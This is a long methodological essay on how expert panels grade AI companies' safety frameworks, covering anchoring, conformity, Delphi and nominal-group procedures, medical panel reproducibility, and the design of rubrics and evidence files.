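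Discussion often changes outcomes little for the time it takes. Research cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* found that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement between separate and agreed scores in the European Union's Marie Curie programme, where usually three experts score a proposal separately and then meet to agree on a result. If a panel's agreed grade is usually close to the average of its separate grades, the organisers could get nearly the same result without a meeting.

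### Seeing another grader's number first

A grader can be influenced without any discussion, just by seeing a number. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then estimated the actual percentage. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

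Expertise gives little protection against being influenced by a number seen beforehand. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect and value a house using information packs that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The gap between the valuations was about $7,400, roughly 41% of the $18,000 gap between the asking prices.

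A colleague's score contains some information about a framework, as an asking price does about a house, so it can be reasonable for a grader to give it some weight. But the grader's score then partly repeats the colleague's, which is a problem for anyone measuring reliability.

SaferAI's reviewers were in a similar position to the estate agents, because they could see a colleague's scores and reasoning. If those scores swayed them as much as the estate agents were swayed, reviewers who saw a score of 75% would end up about 20 points higher than reviewers who saw 25% for the same passage. The true effect could be weaker, because SaferAI's reviewers had the quotation in front of them, or stronger, because they also read their colleague's argument for the score. Stelling and colleagues present the review as a safeguard against subjective judgment. It probably caught inconsistencies between companies,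 but reviewers who start from a colleague's score are poorly placed to notice that it should have been different.

Grant panels work this way by design. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes each member's score as anchored to the scores that the assigned reviewers, usually three, declare publicly. A member who wants to score outside that range is expected to tell the whole panel. This rule must account for some of the 0.67 in the table above.

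Grades from earlier editions of a scorecard can also anchor graders. Everyone who graded for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index could have known that Anthropic's framework got a C+ the previous winter. If graders start from the old grades and adjust them, grades will stay stable between editions even if a panel that had never seen the old ones would have graded quite differently.

### Going along with the group

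Conformity means moving towards other people's judgments because they hold them, regardless of their reasons. Solomon Asch demonstrated it in the 1950s with an easy task. Each member of a group looked at a line and said aloud which of three others had the same length. Only one member was a real participant. The rest were working for Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

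People doing the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the group, participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time on those 12 rounds, and around three quarters did so at least once. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, conformity fell by about three quarters. According to *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, some participants later said they had knowingly given wrong answers so as not to "foul up" the experiment or "arouse anger" in the others.

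Psychologists distinguish this wish for approval from the belief that other people may know better, though both lead graders to change their grades in the same way. Asch's lines were so easy to compare that the wish for approval probably explains much of the conformity he found. On a harder question, such as whether a framework's thresholds are low enough, disagreement from seven colleagues is a good reason to reconsider.

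Most of this research used students, and experts might be more confident in their own judgment. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this with medical school staff who were reviewing 47 research proposals. After 247 reviewers had each scored a proposal, the researchers showed them fake scores from supposed other reviewers, randomly set higher or lower than their own. Given the chance to revise their scores, the reviewers did so 47% of the time, while a control group that saw no other scores made no changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*.

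The reviewers in this experiment saw only scores, with no arguments or mention of passages they had missed. Because they took part anonymously and online, they had little reason to seek approval. Many presumably treated the other scores as information, which would have been sensible if the scores had been real. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than the rest. If a panel's most eminent members rarely change their scores while others do, the final grades will lean towards the eminent members' views, even if each member has one vote.

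The reviewers were also more likely to lower very good scores (64% of the time) than to raise very bad ones (24%). Suppose one grader gives a framework an A, another gives it an F, and each moves one letter toward the other at those rates after seeing the other's grade. On average, the A drops by 0.64 of a letter and the F rises by 0.24, so their mean falls by 0.2. A company whose framework divides the panel would then get a lower grade after the graders see each other's scores, even if no one had found a new fault in the framework.

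### When exchange makes a group more accurate

None of this proves that discussion makes grades worse. Discussion might move two panels towards the right grade, which would also increase agreement between them. Questions with known answers are the easiest way to test whether groups become more accurate when their members see each other's answers.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and earned money for good estimates. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, all the individual answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

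Seeing other answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The students nevertheless grew more confident. The reason a group can converge without improving is a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose a framework deserves a 3 and three graders give it 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, which has a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, which average 1.67, and the variance of their grades is 0.67. If they talk and all settle on 2, the average individual squared error falls to 1 and the variance falls to 0, but the group's squared error is still 1. A reader who saw all three original grades would at least have known that a 3 was possible.

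Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, a network where one person was connected to everybody else, or a control group with no contact. In the equal networks, exchanging estimates made the group more accurate, because the people with the worst first estimates tended to change them the most. In the networks with a central member, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which was often wrong.

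A dominant member can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because the students in Zurich also had equal access to one another's answers. The first estimates may explain the rest. In Zurich, the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, because a few enormous guesses pulled it up. Half the students guessed 170 or fewer, and the true figure was 198.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. It found that equal influence among group members worked better when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while unequal influence worked better when a few guesses were wildly high. A leader picked at random is unlikely to be one of the people who guessed wildly high, so following the leader limits the effect of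 those guesses. Letter grades are closer to the first case because they can't go above an A+ or below an F. Equal influence is therefore probably better for a grading panel, although these experiments all had a correct answer and the quality of a safety framework can't be looked up.

Almaatouq and colleagues describe unequal influence with a formula that also shows what a dominant member does to reliability:

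group's estimate = w × leader's first estimate + (1 − w) × average of everyone's first estimates

If a panel of seven has independent, equally large errors and w is 0.5, the leader's total weight is 0.5 + 0.5/7 = 0.57, and the other six have 0.07 each. The variance of the group's error, as a share of one grader's, is the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.36. With equal weights, it would be 1/7, or 0.14. Since 1/0.36 is about 2.8, the panel is about as reliable as 2.8 graders with equal influence, even if all seven sincerely agree with the result.

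### What discussion is good for

The best argument for discussion is that people miss things in long documents. SaferAI's researchers, for instance, reviewed over 100 pages of frameworks. If each of three graders independently misses a given clause one time in five, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. Graders who compare notes can all take the clause into account, while an average of separate grades includes the errors of anyone who missed it.

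A second reader is most useful where the first found nothing, because a single overlooked sentence is enough to prove a 0% wrong. Stelling and colleagues, for example, gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors. When one reader gives 25% and another gives 50%, there may be no sentence that shows who is right, in which case discussion can only settle whose opinion is adopted.

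Discussion also reveals when a grader has misread a criterion. A grader who mistakenly thinks SaferAI's rubric requires a number for the maximum acceptable risk would mark down every company that describes that risk in words, and a colleague could quickly correct the mistake. This helps reliability only if the rubric already makes the answer clear. If it doesn't, each panel will invent its own answer, as the grant panel did when its chair explained what a 4 meant.

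Graders can get most of these benefits by discussing what the documents contain and what the criteria mean, then setting their final grades in private. The Delphi method and the nominal group technique both include a private vote for this reason.

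## Running a Delphi or nominal-group rating

The Delphi method and the nominal group technique let graders learn from each other before settling on a grade, and both are meant to limit the pressure to agree. In a Delphi, graders exchange their reasons anonymously in writing. In a nominal group, they hold a meeting with rules about when people may speak.

### A Delphi on one framework

Researchers at RAND designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a committee would produce. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list its four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a final result that averages everyone's last answers.

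Suppose seven graders assess the risk governance part of a framework from an invented company, Juniper. A facilitator, who does not grade, runs the process:

1. Each grader reads the framework alone and sends the facilitator a letter grade, with reasons and page references.
2. The facilitator sends everyone the spread of grades, the median and the reasons, all without names.
3. The graders read this material and grade again in private. They are free to keep their first grade.
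4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the grades settle, then averages the last round, with every grader counting equally.

A classical Delphi begins with an open round in which the experts suggest questions. Most organisers skip it to save time, though it would let graders say what a rubric has left out.

Say the first grades for Juniper are B, B, C, C, C, D and F, an average of 1.86 points. In the feedback, one of the graders who gave a B cites a clause on page 31 that requires a yearly outside audit. The graders who gave the D and the F had missed it, and they move up to a C and a D, which raises the average to 2.14. Nobody changes a grade in the third round, so the facilitator stops. The grader who now gives a D has read page 31 but doesn't consider an auditor independent if the company chooses and pays them.

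Rowe and Wright advise stopping the rounds when the answers are stable, even if they still differ. If experts disagree for fundamental reasons, adding rounds in the hope of a consensus would be a mistake. They suggest three rounds are generally enough, though the evidence is thin. In one study they cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while in another the quality of the estimates rose until the fourth.

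The facilitator should write down a definite stopping rule before anyone grades. A panel of seven, for example, could stop once no more than one grader changes a grade in a round, or after three rounds at most. Without such a rule, the organisers can keep adding rounds until they like the result.

### What anonymity does not remove

Because comments are anonymous, a junior researcher's page reference carries as much weight as a famous professor's, and graders can change their minds without embarrassment. In a small field like AI governance, though, some graders may recognise a colleague by a favourite argument.

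Graders can still follow the group's scores when ratings are anonymous. A grader who learns that the median is a C has a reason to move towards a C even if nobody has argued for it. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment, made-up scores swayed reviewers in what was in effect a Delphi round without reasons.

*An Evaluation of Delphi* (Woudenberg, 1991) reviewed the published studies and found no evidence that Delphi panels reach consensus by spreading information among their members. The data suggested that consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, and that the statistical summary of the panel's answers created this pressure.

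If Woudenberg is right, the obvious remedy is to send graders reasons instead of averages. Rowe and Wright tested this in 1996 by giving some participants only averages between rounds, some only reasons, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their answers, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. The others made larger changes that did not tend to be improvements.

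Rowe and Wright still recommend sending the average along with the reasons. For grades, it may be safer to send only the reasons, which would show roughly which way each grader leans without giving anyone a median to copy.

In a classical Delphi, only panelists with extreme answers give reasons. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. One grader might give Juniper a C because a good audit clause makes up for a weak board, while another might give it a C because everything in the document is mediocre. If Juniper later drops the audit clause, only the first grader has a reason to lower the grade.

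The facilitator also has considerable influence. *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, makes the facilitator responsible for passing on important information, since the experts never meet. If the facilitator shortens the point about page 31 to "has audits", the two experts who gave low grades may never look it up. Sending everyone's reasons in full largely avoids this, and seven people's reasons for one grade should fit on a page or two.

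### A nominal group on the same framework

Management researchers Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed the nominal group technique around 1970. Each grader first writes down a grade for Juniper and the reasons for it, without talking to anyone. For simpler questions, this step takes a few minutes of the meeting, but a framework takes hours to read, so graders should do it before they meet.

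The graders then take turns giving one reason at a time, and the facilitator adds each reason to a list that everyone can see. Nobody may argue yet. When the graders run out of reasons, they go through the list, ask what each point means and check it against the framework. Finally, each grader writes down a grade in private, and the facilitator averages the seven grades.

Going round the table is meant to help people who might otherwise say nothing. In an ordinary meeting, the first two speakers can set the topic for the next half hour, and a quiet colleague may never mention a point they noticed in the framework. It also helps if graders give their reasons at this stage but keep their letter grades private, so that nobody hears anyone else's grade before the discussion.

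Because the vote is private, nobody has to defend a final grade in front of the others. But by then everyone knows who holds which view, and a grader may still defer to the professor. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion can give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members. Discussion does, however, let graders question each other directly. Someone who doubts that the audit is independent can ask who pays for it and get an answer within a minute, an exchange that takes a whole round in a Delphi.

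### Procedures that combine the two

Doctors use the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method to judge which patients should have a given operation. According to the user's manual by Fitch and colleagues (2001), a panel usually has nine members. Members receive a review of the medical evidence and rate a long list of cases at home, from 1 (the risks far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the risks). They then meet with a moderator, and each gets a sheet showing their own rating of each case and the other members' ratings without names. After discussing the cases on which they differ, they privately rate every case again.

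The method does not push for consensus and has a rule for split panels. A median from 7 to 9 normally means the operation is appropriate. But if at least three of the nine members rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, the result is "uncertain", whatever the median. Suppose nine graders used this scale for Juniper's safeguards and gave 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The median is 7, but the result would be "uncertain" because a third of the panel thought the safeguards were poor while the rest rated them 7 or 8.

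Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe a similar procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research a question and privately give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best guess. They see the group's answers without names, discuss the evidence in person or online, and privately answer again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

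Asking graders for a range as well as a letter grade would be useful. One grader might give Juniper a C but consider anything from a D to a B- defensible. Another might give it a B- and accept anything from a C to a B. Their grades differ, but each finds the other's reasonable. A third grader who gives a D and would accept nothing above a D+ has a real disagreement with the second.

The Delphi that Alaga and colleagues propose for safety frameworks is also a hybrid, because the graders discuss the anonymous summary in a workshop before they regrade. The panel may repeat the process until it reaches consensus, though Alaga and colleagues don't think this is strictly necessary. They worry that participants will move towards the views of "leading" experts rather than the strongest arguments. The workshop increases this risk, because leading experts may reveal their grades in the discussion even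 though the summary hides who gave which grade. They also expect fewer people to take part because workshops take effort to schedule.

The procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Do graders know who holds which view? | How do they question each other? | What can still sway them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No | In writing, through the facilitator | The group's median, the facilitator's summary |
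| Nominal group | Yes | In a meeting | Reputation, eloquence |
| RAND/UCLA | Once the discussion starts | In a meeting | Reputation, eloquence, the group's first ratings |
| IDEA | Usually, once the discussion starts | In a meeting or online | Reputation, eloquence, the group's first answers |
| Delphi with a workshop | Once the workshop starts | In a workshop | Reputation, eloquence, the group's first grades |

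Every one of these procedures ends with private grades, and none of them can make up for a gap in the evidence file.

### How accurate the results are

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining people's judgments. They counted how often Delphi did better:

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
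|---|---|---|---|
| Average of people who never interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 | 1 | 2 |

(Their 2001 chapter gives one tie with ordinary meetings instead of two.) If Delphi were no better than averaging separate answers, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons about once in 155 tries. If it were no better than ordinary meetings, it would win at least five of six about once in nine tries. The advantage over averaging is therefore fairly well supported, at least if researchers also published their disappointing results, but the advantage over meetings rests on very few studies.

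Most of these experiments used students and a simplified Delphi, often with averages as the only feedback. Rowe and Wright argue that a proper version with real experts might do better. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, notes that few studies have tested the method's validity and that these studies often don't describe the relevant conditions.

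Expertise seems to make a difference. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, panels of computing staff and of naval personnel estimated facts over several rounds. Their accuracy improved when the facts came from their own field and got worse when they did not. A panel of governance scholars might likewise gain from exchanging views on oversight boards but not on how well a company protects its models from theft.

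Eight years before Rowe and Wright's review, a review by Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other methods. Rowe and Wright partly agree, since they also found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures. Their 2001 chapter includes six studies that compare Delphi with the nominal group technique. Two favour nominal groups, one favours Delphi and three show no notable difference.

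Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), one of the two studies in favour of nominal groups, asked 60 groups of seven people to describe the job of a student dormitory counsellor. Nominal groups and Delphi groups both produced more ideas than ordinary meetings, and members of nominal groups were the most satisfied. The task had no correct answer, so the study did not measure accuracy, although Rowe and Wright list it as evidence of more accurate judgments. The results suggest that either method would help a panel that wants to collect as many points about a framework as possible before grading it.

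Graefe and Armstrong (2011) later ran an experiment comparing Delphi, nominal groups, ordinary meetings and prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer. The 227 participants, in 11 groups for each method, estimated percentages for ten factual questions. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. It was also more accurate than the average of people's separate answers, whereas nominal groups were hardly better than that average. Participants nevertheless preferred talking in person.

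Participants in this experiment did not need to pool different knowledge to answer the questions, so they had less to gain from discussion than graders of a long framework would. The experiment therefore probably understates what a nominal group can contribute to a scorecard.

### Why this evidence transfers only partly to grades

Groups can improve on questions with known answers because people who know the answer keep it while people who are guessing change theirs. Graders of safety frameworks may also keep their ratings because they know the document better than the others do. But they may instead keep them because they are strict, or because they are convinced that a framework without a pause commitment is worthless. The average then shifts towards the ratings of the most stubborn members, who may not be the best informed.

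The evidence on accuracy applies to the factual part of a grade, such as whether the framework requires an audit and who chooses the auditor. It has little bearing on how many marks a framework should lose for a missing audit, because no one can look up the right number afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters for reliability. Suppose individual grades vary around the average of all qualified graders with a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from clauses that graders missed or misread and 0.6 from their different standards. If seven graders work separately, the variance of their average grade is 1/7, or 0.14. If they exchange reasons and this corrects all those errors without changing their standards, the variance falls to 0.6/7, or 0.09, so a second panel's grade would probably be closer to the first's. If they also all adopt one member's standards, the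 variance rises to 0.6. The panel's members would then agree perfectly, but their grade would have about four times the variance it would have had if they had worked separately.

Organisers can check whether grades converge because graders come to understand the framework better. They could add questions with clear answers, such as whether the framework names a person who can block a release, and compare the answers from the first and last rounds. If the grades converge but these answers don't become more accurate, the graders have probably learned little about the document from one another.

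### Three medical panels with the same cases

The most direct test of whether a structured panel can be reproduced comes from medicine. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, ran the RAND/UCLA method three times in parallel. Medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers randomly drew three panels of nine from the list, with the same mix of specialties in each. Every panel independently rated the same patient scenarios. The researchers did this for heart operations that restore blood flow and, with separate panels, for hysterectomies:

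| Judgment | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| A heart operation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| A heart operation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| A hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

For the heart operations, raw agreement was about as high on what was inappropriate as on what was necessary, but the kappas were far apart, which can happen when one category is rare. When the researchers applied the panels' ratings to patients who had had the operations, the share of inappropriate cases was twice as high under one panel as under another, but the share of necessary cases varied by only 20%.

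These kappas are much higher than the alpha of −0.05 that Pier and colleagues found between grant panels after discussion. The procedure may explain part of the difference, but the medical scenarios were also easier to rate. They ranged from patients who clearly needed an operation to patients who clearly did not, while most of the grant applications were strong. The doctors also rated short descriptions of specific kinds of patient. They could draw on published research about how such patients fare, whereas no comparable research shows which safety frameworks prevent catastrophes.

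Drawing the three panels at random from a single list made them as alike as possible. Two organisations that each choose their own graders for a scorecard would probably get less similar panels. A kappa of 0.5 for judging whether a framework is inadequate would therefore be a good result. The kappas measure agreement only in the final ratings, so they don't show whether the meetings brought the panels closer together.

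### Delphi studies in AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to rate risks rather than companies, but they faced several of the problems that a panel rating safety frameworks would. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of AI risk in three online rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, the full comments without names, and summaries of them.

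Among other things, the experts rated on five-point scales how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. On a panel of seven, all seven grades would have to be within one letter of the median and at least five exactly on it. Only four of Juniper's final grades (two Bs, four Cs and a D) are on the median, so one more grader would have to switch to a C, and an organiser who had promised a consensus would be tempted to hold another round.

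The experts agreed much more at the top of the scale than in the middle. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the rule, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable, but part of the gap may come from the rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half of the answers to be 5, which is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 is possible with only 20% of the answers on 3 and the rest split evenly above and below. Most framework grades are near the middle of the scale, so a panel using this rule should expect few of them to meet it.

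The researchers set no consensus rule for the severity of the risks. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers reported the combined distributions. Graders could do the same with letters. Putting 60% on a C and 20% each on a B and a D would give readers more information than a C alone.

The survey filled in experts' earlier answers in later rounds to save them time. But an expert who skims a question leaves the old answer in place, so the result looks stable even though nobody has reconsidered it. A panel that stops once its grades are stable should therefore ask graders to enter or confirm every grade in each round.

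Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Dropout at this rate can shift a small panel's grade even if nobody changes their mind. If the grader who gave Juniper a D leaves before the last round, the average rises from 2.14 to 2.33. Rowe and Wright point out that nobody knows whether those who leave a Delphi are the worst experts or just the busiest. Organisers can at least recalculate the result using the last grade from everyone who took part, including those who left.

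Some disagreements remained after three rounds. Saeri and colleagues describe those about vulnerability as mostly factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. Disagreements about responsibility were mostly about values, such as whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for what others do with it, and more data would not resolve them. Disagreements among graders about how much to mark down a company's safety framework for a weak pause commitment are also largely about values.

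More rounds can't fix a badly framed question either. The experts also rated the risk of harm to AI systems, but the survey's scales described harm to people and institutions. Their comments showed that they understood the question in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main figures. A facilitator who sees this with a criterion should correct the wording and collect new first-round grades, because the experts gave the old ones in answer to a different question.

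Another recent project, Evals-Consensus, used a Delphi to agree on good practice for testing AI models. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a protocol that the organisers registered in advance, with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. By June, the project had published its first guidance, after the Delphi and a public consultation, according to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Registering the protocol is a good precaution for a scorecard too, since it prevents the organisers from choosing a consensus rule after seeing the grades.

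The list of items that experts receive also shapes what they can agree on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) used a systematic review of evaluation practices to gather expert opinion in a Delphi on evaluation standards. The paper warns that the review relied on highly cited work and may under-represent newer or marginal views. Experts in such a Delphi can reject a listed item, but they may not think of a missing one unless someone asks.

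When a panel mixes people from different backgrounds, the organisers should look at each group's grades separately, because the published grade can depend on whom they invited. Suppose four academics give a framework a C, three campaigners give it a D, and nobody changes their grade after reading the other side's reasons. The median is a C, but with three academics and four campaigners it would have been a D.

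Some researchers run a Delphi to find such divisions. Alaga and colleagues want the final report to cover disagreements as well as areas of consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) go further in *Governing rapid technological change*, using what they call a policy Delphi to examine the main tensions that experts see in European AI governance. A scorecard run this way could show that graders split over Juniper's audit clause, which is more informative than a grade of C.

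### A workable procedure for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's Index currently works like the first round of a Delphi. To make it a full Delphi, the institute would have to add at least one more round and require graders' comments, which are now optional.

The extra work is manageable. If seven graders separately graded all four parts of the five frameworks in the Summer 2026 edition, each would give 20 grades per round, for a total of 140. Discussing each of the 20 combinations of company and part for 15 minutes, as the grant panels did with each application, would take five hours. Discussing only the eight with the widest spread of grades would take two hours.

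A sensible order would be for graders to grade privately and give reasons, read everyone's full reasons without names, join a call, and then grade privately again. On the call, the facilitator can ask what the framework contains and what the criteria mean, and ask graders not to mention their letter grades. The best-known members should speak last. If some graders are much more eminent than the rest, a second written exchange is safer than a call.

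An institute that can add only one step should add a second written round that includes the graders' reasons, because it needs no meeting and has the best experimental support. Graders could limit this round to the parts where their first grades differed by more than one letter.

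## Designing the rubric, the evidence file and the panel

The organisers of a scorecard make the choices that matter most for its reliability before grading starts. They decide on the questions, the evidence the graders will read and the graders themselves.

### Yes/no items or broad judgments

Graders can answer narrow questions, such as whether a framework names a person who can block a release, or broad ones, such as whether its governance is adequate. There is a strong case for including broad questions, which let experts judge more freely, although graders tend to agree on them less often and the grades may therefore be less reliable.

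Alaga and colleagues defend their broad criteria by arguing that nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. They suggest the ideal one might lean towards training no frontier models until somebody can formally verify that they are safe. Such a framework would have little need for many of the tests and thresholds on a checklist of current practices, so it could score badly on that checklist while being safer than all the others. An expert asked to judge how likely the framework was to keep risks acceptable would probably notice that it was safer.

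The parts of a framework also depend on each other, and a panel that rates each item separately can miss this. Suppose a company sets a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, tests for it every six months and promises strong safeguards for any model that crosses it. Its framework earns a yes on three items. But if the company releases a new model every two months, a dangerous one could be in use for months before anyone tests it.

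A company can also satisfy an item in name only. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its rating scheme for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The scheme requires that an agent cannot run forever, but a developer could meet this requirement by setting an absurdly high limit. An expert with discretion can refuse to give credit for such a limit.

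Experts need practice with feedback to become good judges, which weakens the case for relying on expert judgment here. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that expert judgment is irreplaceable, but they cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's conclusion that expert intuition is valid only when experts have had such practice and the environment is sufficiently regular. Nobody has had this practice with safety frameworks, because nobody has seen which ones prevent a catastrophe. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite decades of research in which simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians' unstructured judgment. Experts are therefore more useful for spotting gaps in a framework than for deciding whether those gaps warrant a C or a D.

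Dividing one broad judgment into several smaller ones may not help much. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues rated the severity and the likelihood of harm on separate scales, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91. They seem to have based both ratings on one overall impression of the risk.

Improving the written standards can help raters agree. Goldfarb and colleagues, who work with the evaluation group Forum AI, had two experts assess AI answers about the news. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality, and 0.72 on neutrality. Forum AI had revised its standards against real examples until outside experts could apply them consistently, whereas the psychiatrists got a finished rubric. However, Forum AI was testing its own method, and judging a news source is probably easier than judging whether a safety framework would work.

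A sensible rubric uses both kinds of question and keeps the answers separate. Graders first answer yes/no items about what the framework contains, so that they agree on the facts as far as possible. They then grade the adequacy of each of the four parts, listing the gaps they see before choosing a letter. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to grade research plans with an AI model. In early experiments, the model's scores were better grounded when it had to list violations of general guidelines than when it gave a yes/no answer or a number directly.

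### Rewriting one criterion

One of SaferAI's 65 criteria is that a company defines its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk domain. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75%, OpenAI and xAI 50%, and Google DeepMind 10%. Organisers could replace the seven-point scale with two questions for each domain:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework describe a specific harmful outcome? | A scenario, a number of deaths or an amount of damage, even if it covers several domains | "Severe harm" with no definition |
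| Does the framework make that outcome a limit on the risk the company will take? | The company says it will not accept the outcome | The outcome is only an example or background |

Google DeepMind's framework becomes easy to grade, and two graders should both answer no in every domain. The version that SaferAI scored linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and it set no limit for misalignment.

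xAI set a limit for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but none for loss of control. If misuse is one domain, xAI has a limit in one of two. If biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are separate domains, it has a limit in three of four. Two graders could read the text in exactly the same way and still give scores of 50% and 75%. The organisers therefore have to fix the list of domains in advance.

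Graders could still disagree about Meta. Its framework describes outcomes such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and calls them "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". One grader might emphasise "must" and answer yes to the second question. Another might emphasise "strive" and answer no, because Meta could try and fail, and the framework doesn't specify how much risk of failure the company would accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm raises a similar question, because a company can define a harm without setting a limit.

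The organisers can settle such cases with a written ruling, for example that "must strive to prevent" counts as a limit. They should keep a list of these rulings and apply each one to every company, including those already graded. Graders with the same list should then decide settled cases the same way, although new wording will always raise others.

The two questions also don't cover whether a limit is strict enough. xAI's figure of a hundred deaths and OpenAI's figure of thousands both count as specific outcomes. When scoring adequacy, graders have to decide whether a company that stayed just within its own limit would be safe enough.

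### What goes into the evidence file

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the organisers should set a cut-off date and save a copy of every document with its version number. Naik and colleagues did this for the 30 agents they rated, recording the exact version of each agent's code and storing the evidence files and the quotations behind each rating so that others can rate the same material again.

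Their results also show how much an evidence file can matter. Three AI graders rated each agent on 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, and could decline to rate a capability if they lacked evidence. A program compiled the evidence file from the agent's code and documentation, up to a maximum length. The graders typically saw 11 files per agent, though a typical agent had more than 130. Naik and colleagues then compared pairs of panels:

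| | Different panels, same file | Different panels, usually different files |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, with "could not assess" counted as an answer | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Alpha, only where both panels gave a rating | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Same overall level | 27 of 30 agents | 11 of 22 agents |

The panel changed in both columns, so a change of graders alone can't explain the drop from 0.80 to 0.63. The comparison is imperfect because the second column covers only 22 of the agents. For some of those, the evidence file did not change, so 0.63 probably overestimates agreement with a new file. In the first column, the second panel could open only its evidence file, while the first panel may have looked at other files.

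In a smaller, better-controlled test, 6 of 54 safety capability ratings changed when a new panel rated the same file. When a new panel rated a file that the program had rebuilt to put safety-related code first, 23 of 54 changed, though no agent moved to a different overall level.

Much of the disagreement was about whether there was enough evidence to rate a capability. Naik and colleagues checked every case where graders had not rated a capability that helped decide an agent's level. Each time, the graders had named material that existed but was not in their file. This affected the overall levels most, because one missing rating could leave a level undecided.

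All the graders were AI models from one family, so the figures may not apply to human graders, who can open the framework and look for a missing clause. But people compiling files for a scorecard choose and summarise passages by judgment instead of by a fixed rule, so two of their files could differ even more.

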